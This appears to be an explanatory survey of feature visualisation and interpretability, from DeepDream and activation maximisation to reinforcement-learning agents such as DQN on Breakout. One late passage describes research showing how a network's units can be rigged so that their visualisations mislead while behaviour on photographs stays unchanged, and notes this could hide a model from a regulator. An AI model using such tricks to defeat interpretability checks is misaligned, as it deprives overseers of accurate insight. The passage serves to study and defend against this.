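# Visualising the strategies that deep networks learn, from DeepDream to reinforcement-learning agents

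## What it means to see a strategy in a trained network

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned. Training gives the network its abilities by adjusting a very large set of numbers, and nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. One way to do this is to make pictures. DeepDream and related methods alter an image until some part of a network responds strongly, and researchers treat the altered image as evidence of what that part detects. It is much less clear whether such pictures can show a strategy, meaning the way a network goes about its task as a whole.

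*Feature Visualization* (2017), for example, used optimisation to produce images for a single unit in GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs. The first image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and downward-curving edges. The researchers then generated several images that differed from one another. Some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. The real photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

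*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how DeepMind's program DQN plays Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall first, so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. This description covers a whole course of play without identifying which parts of the network produce it. The picture of fur does concern an identifiable part, but it doesn't show what the network does with that part.

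### Networks, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list. A neuron computes one number in the new list. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Training adjusts the weights.

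The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes code for a small network that plays Atari games. Its input is a stack of four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. The first layer has 32 channels. Each channel is a detector that the layer applies at every position in the image, so it produces a 20-by-20 grid of activations instead of a single number. Two similar layers with 64 channels each feed a layer of 512 neurons, and the last layer has one output for each action the game allows. "Unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel. Researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in one layer, because a single unit may not represent a single idea. For example, one unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and cars.

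For any activation or output, calculus can answer a simple question: if this pixel became slightly brighter, how much would the result rise or fall? The gradient is the full list of answers, one for each number in the input, which makes 28,224 of them for the Atari network. It therefore says how to change the input in order to raise the output. Write x for the input, a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit and η for a small step size. One step is then

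x ← x + η ∇ₓ a(x)

and repeating it is activation maximisation. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the picture changes. (Training uses gradients too, but there the data stay fixed and the weights change.) A gradient is accurate only close to the current input, so the procedure has to recompute it at every step, and the final picture can depend on the starting one.

### How an agent learns Breakout

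A classifier learns from examples labelled with correct answers, while a reinforcement-learning agent learns only from a score. At each step, the agent receives a state, here the last four frames, and chooses an action, such as moving the paddle left. The game then returns a reward and the next state. One complete game is called an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

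Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If γ is 0.9, a brick that falls on the third step counts for 0.81 times as much as one that falls on the first. The value of a state is the discounted total the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A Q-value is the total it can expect if it takes a particular action first. The Atari network outputs one Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest, except when it moves at random to explore. Other agents have networks that output a policy and a value directly.

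Q-learning, the method behind DQN, corrects each estimate by means of the estimate that follows it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 2.0, the action earns one point, and the best Q-value in the next state is 3.0. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. If α is 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the target, to 2.17.

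A rule that looks only one step ahead can produce far-sighted play. Breaking through the wall leads to a long run of points, so the states just before the breakthrough gain in value, and then the states before those. Eventually a shot at the edge of the wall can have a higher Q-value than a shot at the middle, even though each removes one brick. DeepMind's trace of the value estimate during a game of Breakout fits this account. The estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 as the ball was about to break through, and passed 23 once it had. The network's output therefore reflected that a large payoff was near, but the trace does not show whether the agent aimed at the edge to get that payoff.

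An agent needs more than one frame to tell which way the ball is moving, and four are enough. Other tasks need a longer memory, because the agent sees only part of its surroundings at any time. A recurrent network keeps this memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and uses in the next decision. The same frame can then lead to different actions, depending on what came before it.

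### Two senses of "strategy"

A strategy here means a consistent way that a network turns inputs into decisions, either across many inputs or over a sequence of actions. It is a pattern within an agent's policy, which fixes what the agent does in every possible state, and it is simple enough for a person to describe in a sentence or two. Calling the pattern a strategy does not imply that the network has intentions.

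For a classifier, the pattern is typically a cue that the network relies on across many inputs, and it may be the wrong cue. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, until a careful examination showed that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see them. Machine-learning researchers borrowed his name for models that solve a task by unintended cues, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a model, which recognised horses largely by a source tag that happened to appear on horse photographs.

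For an agent, a strategy is more often a goal or plan that it follows over time. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the same word for the Breakout tunnel, but a claim about a plan needs different evidence from a claim about a cue. One can test a claim about a cue on a still image, by cutting out the tag and checking whether the answer "horse" weakens. A claim about a plan has to be tested over a sequence of events. Someone who claims that the Breakout agent is trying to open a tunnel should be able to predict what it does if an experimenter puts the missing bricks back halfway through, or opens a gap at the other end. An agent that only had a habit of hitting the ball to the left would produce the same tunnel in ordinary games, so it takes an altered game to tell the two apart.

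### Four questions, and what their answers are worth

Most methods for explaining networks answer one of four questions. The last column puts each question to the Breakout agent.

| Question | Family of methods | For example |
|---|---|---|
| What excites this part? | Activation maximisation and dataset examples find inputs that make a unit or direction strongly active. | Which screens most excite a given channel? |
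| What mattered for this output? | Attribution scores each part of an input or layer by its contribution to one output. | Which pixels counted towards "left" in this frame? |
| What information is stored here? | Probes are small models that learn to read a given piece of information from activations. | Do the 512 neurons hold the fact that the tunnel is open? |
| What changes after an intervention? | Interventions alter an input, an activation or a weight and measure the effect. | Where does the agent send the ball once the bricks are back? |

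The answers to these questions are easy to confuse. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimised images have a causal advantage over photographs, because optimisation separates what activates a unit from what merely tends to accompany its activation. This seems right for the unit, but the network's final decision may hardly depend on that unit. Probes have a similar weakness, since they can detect information that the network never uses. Attribution starts from an actual decision, but covers only one at a time. Interventions come closest to testing cause and effect, but they test only the changes that researchers think to make, and an edited screen may be one that the agent would never meet in play.

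Attribution scores collected over time can support conclusions about an agent's strategy that no single heat map could. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks these scores throughout an agent's training. The scores revealed unintended strategies that the reward had encouraged, and their patterns corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour.

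### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph follows. This complicates even the choice of examples to study. If an agent always tunnels on the left, its own games contain hardly any screens with a tunnel on the right, so an explanation based on those games cannot show what the agent would do there. The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly, and with six actions available, ten decisions in a row allow about 60 million.

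A single frame also doesn't show an agent's plan. If the paddle is under the ball and there is a gap in the wall above, the agent may be trying to get the ball through the gap, or it may just be following the ball. A heat map might well highlight the ball in both cases.

Activation maximisation also faces a technical obstacle when applied to agents. In a classifier, the whole path from pixels to answer lies inside the network, so a gradient can follow it from end to end. An agent's action affects the next frame through the game's own program, which gradients generally cannot pass through. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues add in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* that an agent may use its environment as a memory. Optimising a single frame is still possible, but it leaves out whatever the agent coordinates over time.

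Agents with similar scores can play in different ways, so performance figures do not show which strategy an agent has learned. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues that understanding an agent takes more than comparing reward curves, and applies tools from neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

### What the field chooses to explain

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, by what each method explains and how. A method can explain the agent's policy as a whole, one sequence of interactions with the environment, or one action in one state. The survey counts 176 works that address the policy, 90 that address a single action and only 13 that address a sequence. Saulières attributes this imbalance to the influence of work on classifiers, where methods explain either one decision or the entire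 model. That is plausible, since 32 of the 54 works that explain an action by features of the state use saliency maps, which are heat maps over the pixels like those researchers make for image classifiers.

Half of the policy-level works (88) express the policy in a readable form such as a decision tree, and 54 of those learn the readable policy directly. Learning it directly is a sensible way to avoid the problem, but it doesn't help someone who already has an opaque network and wants to know what it learned. Only ten policy-level works are visual analyses, and just three of these map how the network represents game states internally. The figure of 13 understates the interest in sequences, because it excludes another 13 works that summarise an agent by selecting informative stretches of its play. Saulières files these under policy because the clips are meant to convey the agent's general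 behaviour.

Few papers in any of these groups compare methods. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement-learning agents, and 55 include a user study. When two methods explain the same agent differently, there is often no published evidence on which to prefer.

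## An image classifier: making pictures of what a network responds to

Each weight of a first-layer unit belongs to one pixel, so printing the weights as brightness values shows a picture, such as an edge or a pen stroke. Deeper units take their input from other units, so their weights show nothing recognisable when printed. To visualise these units, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits them with introducing the method.

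Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained without labels, some on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and others on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. For each unit, they started the search from nine different random images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which was mostly specific to that unit. Some patterns from the third layer resembled digits. But on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to a single pattern. They suggested that the method may have worked at first only because the images were so simple.

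Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved to a classifier that had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised the output for a class instead of a hidden unit, and had to choose between two versions of that output. The network first computes a score S for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(j), where the sum runs over all classes j

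The probability of "goose" can rise because the score for "goose" rises, or because all the other scores fall. We learn little about geese from an image that only suppresses the other 999 classes, so Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported the same in *Feature Visualization*, though they noted that the probability might just be harder to optimise.

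### The algorithm

In general, the search maximises the activation minus a penalty:

maximise a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is large for the kinds of image that the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = |x|², the sum of the squared pixel values. Erhan and colleagues used no penalty and instead rescaled the image to a fixed |x| after every step. The search runs as follows.

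1. Fill x with random noise. (Simonyan and colleagues started from a uniform image.)
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to x.
3. Take a small step along it: x ← x + η(∇a(x) − λ∇R(x)).
4. Stop if the objective has almost ceased to rise, or after a set number of steps. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Olah and colleagues made most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* with 2,560 steps of an optimiser called Adam, which adapts the step for each number separately. They set the step size to 0.05.

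For example, a unit with two inputs and weights w = (3, 4) has activation w·x = 3x₁ + 4x₂. If the penalty is 0.5|x|², the gradient of the objective is (3 − x₁, 4 − x₂). This is zero at x = (3, 4), so that is the best input, and the activation there is 9 + 16 = 25.

Suppose the search starts from zero with a step size of 0.1. The gradient at zero is (3, 4), so the first step leads to (0.3, 0.4). The gradient there is (2.7, 3.6), so the second step leads to (0.57, 0.76). Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the target, so 22 steps cover about 90% of the original distance. With a step size above 2, each step would overshoot the target and land further from it than before.

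Without the penalty, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Every step adds (0.3, 0.4) to the input and 2.5 to the activation, and the input grows without bound. In this example the penalty affects only the length of the best input. Doubling the penalty gives (1.5, 2), which points the same way. The best input is a scaled copy of the weights, as Erhan and colleagues observed for first-layer units in general. In a deep network the activation is no longer a weighted sum of the inputs and can have many peaks, and the choice of penalty can change what the picture shows.

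### Dumbbells with arms, and DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described how to turn noise into a picture of a banana. The method worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. One network's images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

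This was an early sign of a shortcut, an unintended cue like the source tag on the horse photographs. However, the pictures do not show how much the network depended on arms. Maximising a score adds whatever raises it, whether or not recognition requires it, so the same network might have easily recognised a dumbbell on a rack. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells alone would have shown this, but the post reports no such test.

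The technique that became known as DeepDream comes from the same post. It differs from ordinary activation maximisation in two ways: it usually starts from a photograph, and it has no chosen unit. Instead, it takes a whole layer and maximises the sum of the squared activations:

maximise Σ aᵢ(x)²

The square produces this effect because the gradient of the sum is 2 Σ aᵢ ∇aᵢ, so each unit influences the change in proportion to its current activation. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the bird-related units start out slightly more active than others, and the next step makes the cloud more birdlike, which widens the difference. Early layers produce strokes and simple ornament, while later ones produce whole objects. The original photograph also affects what appears. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

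Miller recounts in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev wrote the code just after midnight on 18 May 2015. His first subject was a cat. In the resulting image, the cat had extra eyes on its head and haunches and doglike features all over its body. Miller points out that the network's training photographs covered 118 breeds of dog. Both Erhan and colleagues and Simonyan and colleagues had already kept the weights fixed and let the image change, an idea Miller presents as Mordvintsev's own. Mordvintsev's method was new in starting from a photograph and letting the layer's existing activations set the target.

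A DeepDream picture is weaker evidence about a network than a picture made for a single unit. The dogs in the cat suggest that the layer contains many dog detectors, but they don't identify those units or show that the classifier would have labelled the cat a dog. Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that the technique gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are.

### Why the plain method produces noise

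On a full-sized classifier, the search without any penalty yields an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people cannot recognise but that good classifiers assign to a class with 99.99% confidence, including static labelled as a lion. They found such images with evolutionary algorithms as well as with gradients, so the search method is not the only cause.

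Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Suppose a unit gives each of 10,000 pixels a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the difference is too small for a person to notice, but the activation rises by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. A visible shape of 100 pixels would raise it as much only if each of those pixels changed by 1.0, the full range. A penalty on |x|² favours the faint change in this case, because the penalty is 1 for the faint change and 100 for the visible shape. Training does little to prevent this, since it uses photographs, which almost never contain such patterns.

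The network's structure also contributes to the noise. Many layers skip positions as they move across the image, or merge neighbouring activations into one. According to Olah and colleagues, each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which then enters the image step by step. They added that nobody fully understood why the noise forms.

### Remedies, and the bias each one adds

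To get a readable picture, researchers have to restrict the search to images that look at least somewhat natural. Any such restriction is based on an assumption about what images are like, which also affects the picture. These assumptions come from photographs, and activation maximisation has worked much less well on Atari agents, whose screens look quite different.

**Smoothness penalties.** The simplest way to reduce noise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly after each step. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties of this general kind, because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise. Smoothing also suppresses real edges, since they too are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a unit that detects fine texture may appear to respond most to smooth patterns. Edge-preserving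 filters reduce this problem slightly.

**Random shifts and rotations.** Noise usually activates a unit only if each pixel is in exactly the right place, whereas an eye can still activate it after a small shift. Before each step, Olah and colleagues therefore randomly moved the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. Only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. The method presumably works less well for units that respond to an exact position or angle.

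**Fourier parametrisation.** Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of light to fine stripes. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. Olah and colleagues rescaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, then adjusted the waves instead of the pixels. A step of a given size then alters broad shapes much more than fine detail. They treated colours similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training photographs.

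Rescaling does not change which images are peaks of the objective, but it can change which peak the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it did this or only made the search faster. The ordinary search was still improving after very many steps, which suggests that it might eventually have reached the same peak, but rescaling seemed to reduce noise even when used alone. In practice it tends to produce broad shapes and familiar colour combinations.

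**Magnitude constraints.** A wave's magnitude is its strength, and its phase determines where its crests fall. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), by Fel and colleagues, introduced MACO, which fixes all the magnitudes and optimises only the phases. Fine stripes can then move but cannot get stronger. The magnitudes also determine |x|, so fixing them keeps the input's length constant, as Erhan's method does.

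*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the first method to give usable pictures for large modern networks without a learned model of images. Even with MACO, a vision transformer was harder to interpret than two older convolutional networks in Fel and colleagues' user study. The method is also biased by design, because it gives every picture the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. That mixture may suit a unit that responds to an animal in long grass, but not one that responds to a clear sky.

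**Learned generators.** A stronger restriction is to let a second network draw the picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a list of numbers z, the latent vector, into a realistic image. The search changes z and leaves the weights of both networks alone:

maximise a(G(z)) − λ|z|

They set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in z within a range typical of real photographs. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from activations in a classifier called CaffeNet and to make its reconstructions hard to distinguish from real images.

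The pictures were far more lifelike than earlier ones, and Nguyen and colleagues drew conclusions from their details. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass cannot show whether the "lawn mower" unit responds to the grass. They argued that if an optimised image also contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to it. But a generator that has learned from similar photographs may add grass even if the unit does not respond to it, and *Feature Visualization* warns that with a strong image model it can be unclear which network a detail came from. Nguyen and colleagues did argue that the overall structure of their pictures did not come from the generator. Removing the grass from real photographs and measuring the unit's score would be a more direct test of whether it responds to grass.

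Other results in the same paper show the generator's influence. The pictures were best when the generator had been built for the network under study, and worse for networks with a different architecture. Human and animal faces came out badly even when another method showed that a unit responded to them. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings for image quality, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit. A more convincing picture is therefore not necessarily a better guide to what excites the unit.

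**A distribution in place of a single best image.** Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to the search for a maximum itself. They ask how the whole range of natural images would have to shift for a feature to become more active on average. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation of the feature. Of all the distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to p is

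q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where β is larger if the required activation is higher. "Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The method then draws several images from q at random.

In the two-input example, if natural images followed a bell curve around zero, log p(x) would equal −0.5|x|² plus a constant. With s(x) = w·x and β = 1, q is then a bell curve of the same width around (3, 4). The earlier method returns the centre of this curve, while the new one returns points scattered around it. The difference hardly matters with two inputs, but with 10,000, almost all the points lie about 100 units from the centre, so the centre is unlike nearly every image it is supposed to represent. Zhou and colleagues see this as a general fault of activation maximisation, which produces images that are extreme but not typical.

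They draw the images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each of many steps. At each step they add a push along the gradient of the feature's activation. They tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision network, where each feature was a pattern of activity that a second network had learned to separate out. They compared the method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. All three methods reached similar activations. Four human raters scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared idea, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer.

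That is a large difference, though it comes from a small study by the method's own developers. The study measured clarity, and later experiments have tested separately whether optimised images help people predict a network's behaviour and whether someone can manipulate a network to produce misleading ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model of natural images is biased towards natural-looking pictures and may leave out unnatural patterns to which the network does respond. This is a serious drawback for someone looking for shortcuts the network has learned, because the unnatural patterns may be the ones that matter. The method is also slower than MACO and needs more memory.

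### From one unit towards the whole network

A modest first step is to make several pictures for the same unit, as Olah and colleagues did for the dog-fur unit. They optimised the images together and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. They measured similarity by comparing which channels tended to be active together in each image.

For a unit in a later layer, this produced pictures of several kinds of ball, where the ordinary method had produced one picture. The extra term introduces its own bias, because an image can satisfy it by including something irrelevant. Stray eyes sometimes appeared only for this reason. Real photographs are still useful because a collection of them can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately, while optimisation shows only extremes.

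Instead of the activation of a single unit, the search can maximise a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. If h(x) is the list of activations and v is the list of weights, this sum is v·h(x), and v is called a direction. When Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, they obtained a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave meaningful pictures too, though less often than single units did. But a layer with hundreds of units has infinitely many directions, and in 2017 Olah and colleagues said they had almost no idea how to choose among them.

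Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, visualised combinations of activations that occur in real photographs. They passed one million training photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded one layer's activations at a single random position in each, as a list of perhaps 512 numbers. A program placed similar lists close together on a flat map, which the researchers divided into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the lists and used activation maximisation to make a picture of the average. They labelled each cell with the class it most supported, estimated by multiplying the activations by the gradient of each class score.

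The result is an atlas of small pictures. In a middle layer, animal heads gradually change into fur, then into legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then into sand and water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. Carter and colleagues could see how the network assembles a class by keeping only the cells that contribute to it. For "fireboat", the middle-layer cells showed windows, cranes and water. The cells with windows contributed even more to "streetcar" than to "fireboat", so the water presumably helps to separate the two classes.

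Comparing classes also exposed mistakes. One of the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked partly like a baseball. Carter and colleagues suspected that the same detector responded to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. They tested this by pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer changed to "baseball". In Google's announcement of the work, Carter (2019) called this a shortcut.

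This is stronger evidence than the dumbbell pictures, because the researchers used the atlas to predict how the network would behave and then checked. They tried ten sample patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and the patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two in five images. Choosing the best corner and size for each patch raised the rate to about one in two. As a control, they compared each patch with a square of random noise, in case the patches worked merely by covering part of the original object.

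Carter and colleagues acknowledged limits to these results. They tested only one network, many pairs of classes yielded no such patch, and some patches suggested by the atlas worked poorly. Adding noodles, for instance, did little to make the network classify a frying pan as a wok. A success rate of two in five also means that other evidence in the image usually outweighed the false cue.

The atlas contains only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it does not show how the network responds to anything else. The map also depends on the settings of the program that draws it, and atlases of two similar networks are hard to compare. Most importantly, each cell is an average taken at single positions, so the atlas shows the features that go into a decision but not how the network combines them. People found the baseball by comparing two particular classes and noticing something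 strange. With 1,000 classes there are almost 500,000 such pairs, and the atlas does not indicate which ones are worth checking.

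## The same kind of classifier tested: do the pictures explain its behaviour?

If an optimised image explains a unit, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new photograph. As far as they knew, the researchers who measured this for units inside a network were the first to do so, eleven years after activation maximisation was introduced.

### Predicting a unit's response

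*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used GoogLeNet and the method that Olah and colleagues had applied to the dog-fur unit. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These reference images were either optimised images or dataset examples. Participants then chose which of two new photographs they expected to activate the channel more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

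In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with dataset examples. Without reference images they were close to chance. They were also more confident with dataset examples, and almost four seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 people, the comparable figures were 72% and 91%. Optimised images therefore give some information about a unit, but less than a handful of real photographs.

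The second experiment included people who knew such networks well, and they did no better than the others. Picking channels for their clear pictures rather than at random made no significant difference either. That second result is mildly reassuring about the pictures in publications, although a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

Dataset examples may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair if the aim is to predict responses to photographs, but a person can match one dog photograph to nine others without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, ears or whole dogs. The test photographs also came from the two ends of the channel's range of responses, so people would probably do worse on ordinary ones.

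Several of the same researchers then designed a task in which general resemblance would not help. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to fur should choose the copy in which the fur is visible.

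The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the results of 50 in each of five conditions. Chance was again 50%. Participants with optimised images scored 67%, and those with no reference images scored 60%. Those shown dataset examples, a mixture of optimised images and dataset examples, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch scored 66% to 67%. Simply choosing the copy whose main object was less covered, which requires no reference images, scored 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

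With optimised images, participants thus scored seven points higher than with no images and about four points higher than a crude rule. The large lead of dataset examples disappeared, perhaps because both options now came from the same photograph. These scores are averages over units that varied widely. Some were easy to predict, but for many, accuracy was close to chance. The task also has limited resolution, because a square of fixed size may cover several features at once and the two activations hardly differed in some pairs. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger.

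A later control experiment raised doubts about the task of choosing between two photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% on one network and 46 others scored 53.6% on another. They could still see the weakly activating images, so they could rule out an answer by inferring what the unit does not respond to.

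Some of the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured may come from the same process of elimination. But that cannot account for the whole lead of dataset examples over optimised images, because dataset examples still led, by 73% to 64%, when participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

### Misleading pictures from a network that behaves normally

These studies used an ordinary network and tested only how much people could learn from its pictures. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with access to a network can change its pictures almost at will while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

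They exploited the fact that the search for an optimised image begins with noise and ends with something that still does not look like a photograph. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for anything that occurs during such a search. They then combined E with two existing units, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, to make a new unit A:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

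A = B + C

Here k is a very large number, say 1,000. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 9 and D = 2. Since E is 1, B is zero and C is 9, so A is 9, the same as the feather unit. During a search E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The gradient then leads only towards whatever raises D, so the unit's optimised image is a doughnut even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, so that each class had the picture of a different class. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally made a mistake. By replacing D with a fixed pattern, they could make the units' pictures show the Mona Lisa.

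Another version needs no separate classifier. In ResNet-50, also a network for classifying photographs, they gave each unit in one layer an extra component that stays at zero for photographs and becomes active only at the higher levels of activation that optimised images usually reach. All 512 units in the layer then produced almost the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on optimised images, though Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible. Dataset examples would expose the doughnut trick, because the photographs that most activate unit A still show feathers. More generally, activation maximisation has no step that ties the picture to the unit's behaviour on photographs. In an unaltered network the picture may match that behaviour, but this needs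 checking.

### Do optimised images take the same path through the network?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed such a check for ordinary networks. If a network processes an optimised image for "cat" as it does a photograph of a cat, the image should activate many of the same units, such as detectors for paws. The researchers therefore compared activations layer by layer. Activations for two photographs of the same class should be about as similar as one can expect, and those for photographs of different classes give a lower reference point. By this measure, an optimised image should resemble photographs of its own class about as closely as they resemble one another.

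In a poster on the same work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues report that images optimised for GoogLeNet's last layer took very different paths from photographs throughout the first two-thirds of the layers. They conclude that the pictures do not explain how networks process natural images.

This counts against treating the picture as a record of how the network gets from a photograph to the answer "cat". It is weaker evidence against using the picture to show what the final unit detects. A pencil drawing of a cat lacks colour and fur texture, so it presumably also activates different early units from a photograph, yet it could still show correctly that the final unit responds to cats. Only the unit's responses to photographs can settle whether the unit does respond to cats.

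### What a maximum leaves open

Even if the search works perfectly, an optimised image shows only where a function has its highest value. Searching downwards can find the lowest value too, but neither result determines the function's values in between.

Let x, between 0 and 1, be the proportion of a picture that shows fur, and consider two possible units:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰

Both f and g have their maximum of 1 at x = 1 and their minimum of 0 at x = 0, so both produce the same picture full of fur. They differ everywhere in between: when fur fills half the picture, f is 0.5 and g is about 0.001. f rises steadily with the amount of fur, while g stays close to zero until fur nearly fills the picture.

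With two inputs, even simple weighted sums become ambiguous. Let x₁ be the amount of fur and x₂ the visibility of a dog's nose, again from 0 to 1. Compare 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ with 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both are highest when fur and nose are fully present and lowest when both are absent. For a dog seen from behind, with plenty of fur and no nose, the first sum gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. The optimised image contains fur and a nose in either case, and does not reveal which of them the unit depends on. (The penalty from the earlier two-input example would tell these two apart, but only because they are weighted sums.)

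Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Someone who knows a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks, no method of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person also knows that training minimised the network's error on its data. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Strong assumptions help. For example, the two extremes and their inputs fully determine a straight line in one variable, and if a function is known to change slowly enough, one can tell which extreme a value is closer to.

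These are worst-case results. For any way of interpreting the pictures, there is some function for which the interpretation fails badly on at least one input, which might be static that nobody would show to a classifier. The proof is therefore compatible with people scoring 82% on photographs. But because the method itself has no guarantee, confidence in the pictures has to come from experiments on particular networks.

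Geirhos and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the pictures work better. People found units somewhat easier to interpret when the gradient kept nearly the same direction over the first steps of the search, which suggests that units closer to a weighted sum are easier to understand. The correlation between the change in direction and the interpretability score was modest (−0.36), and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

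### From a picture to a tested hypothesis

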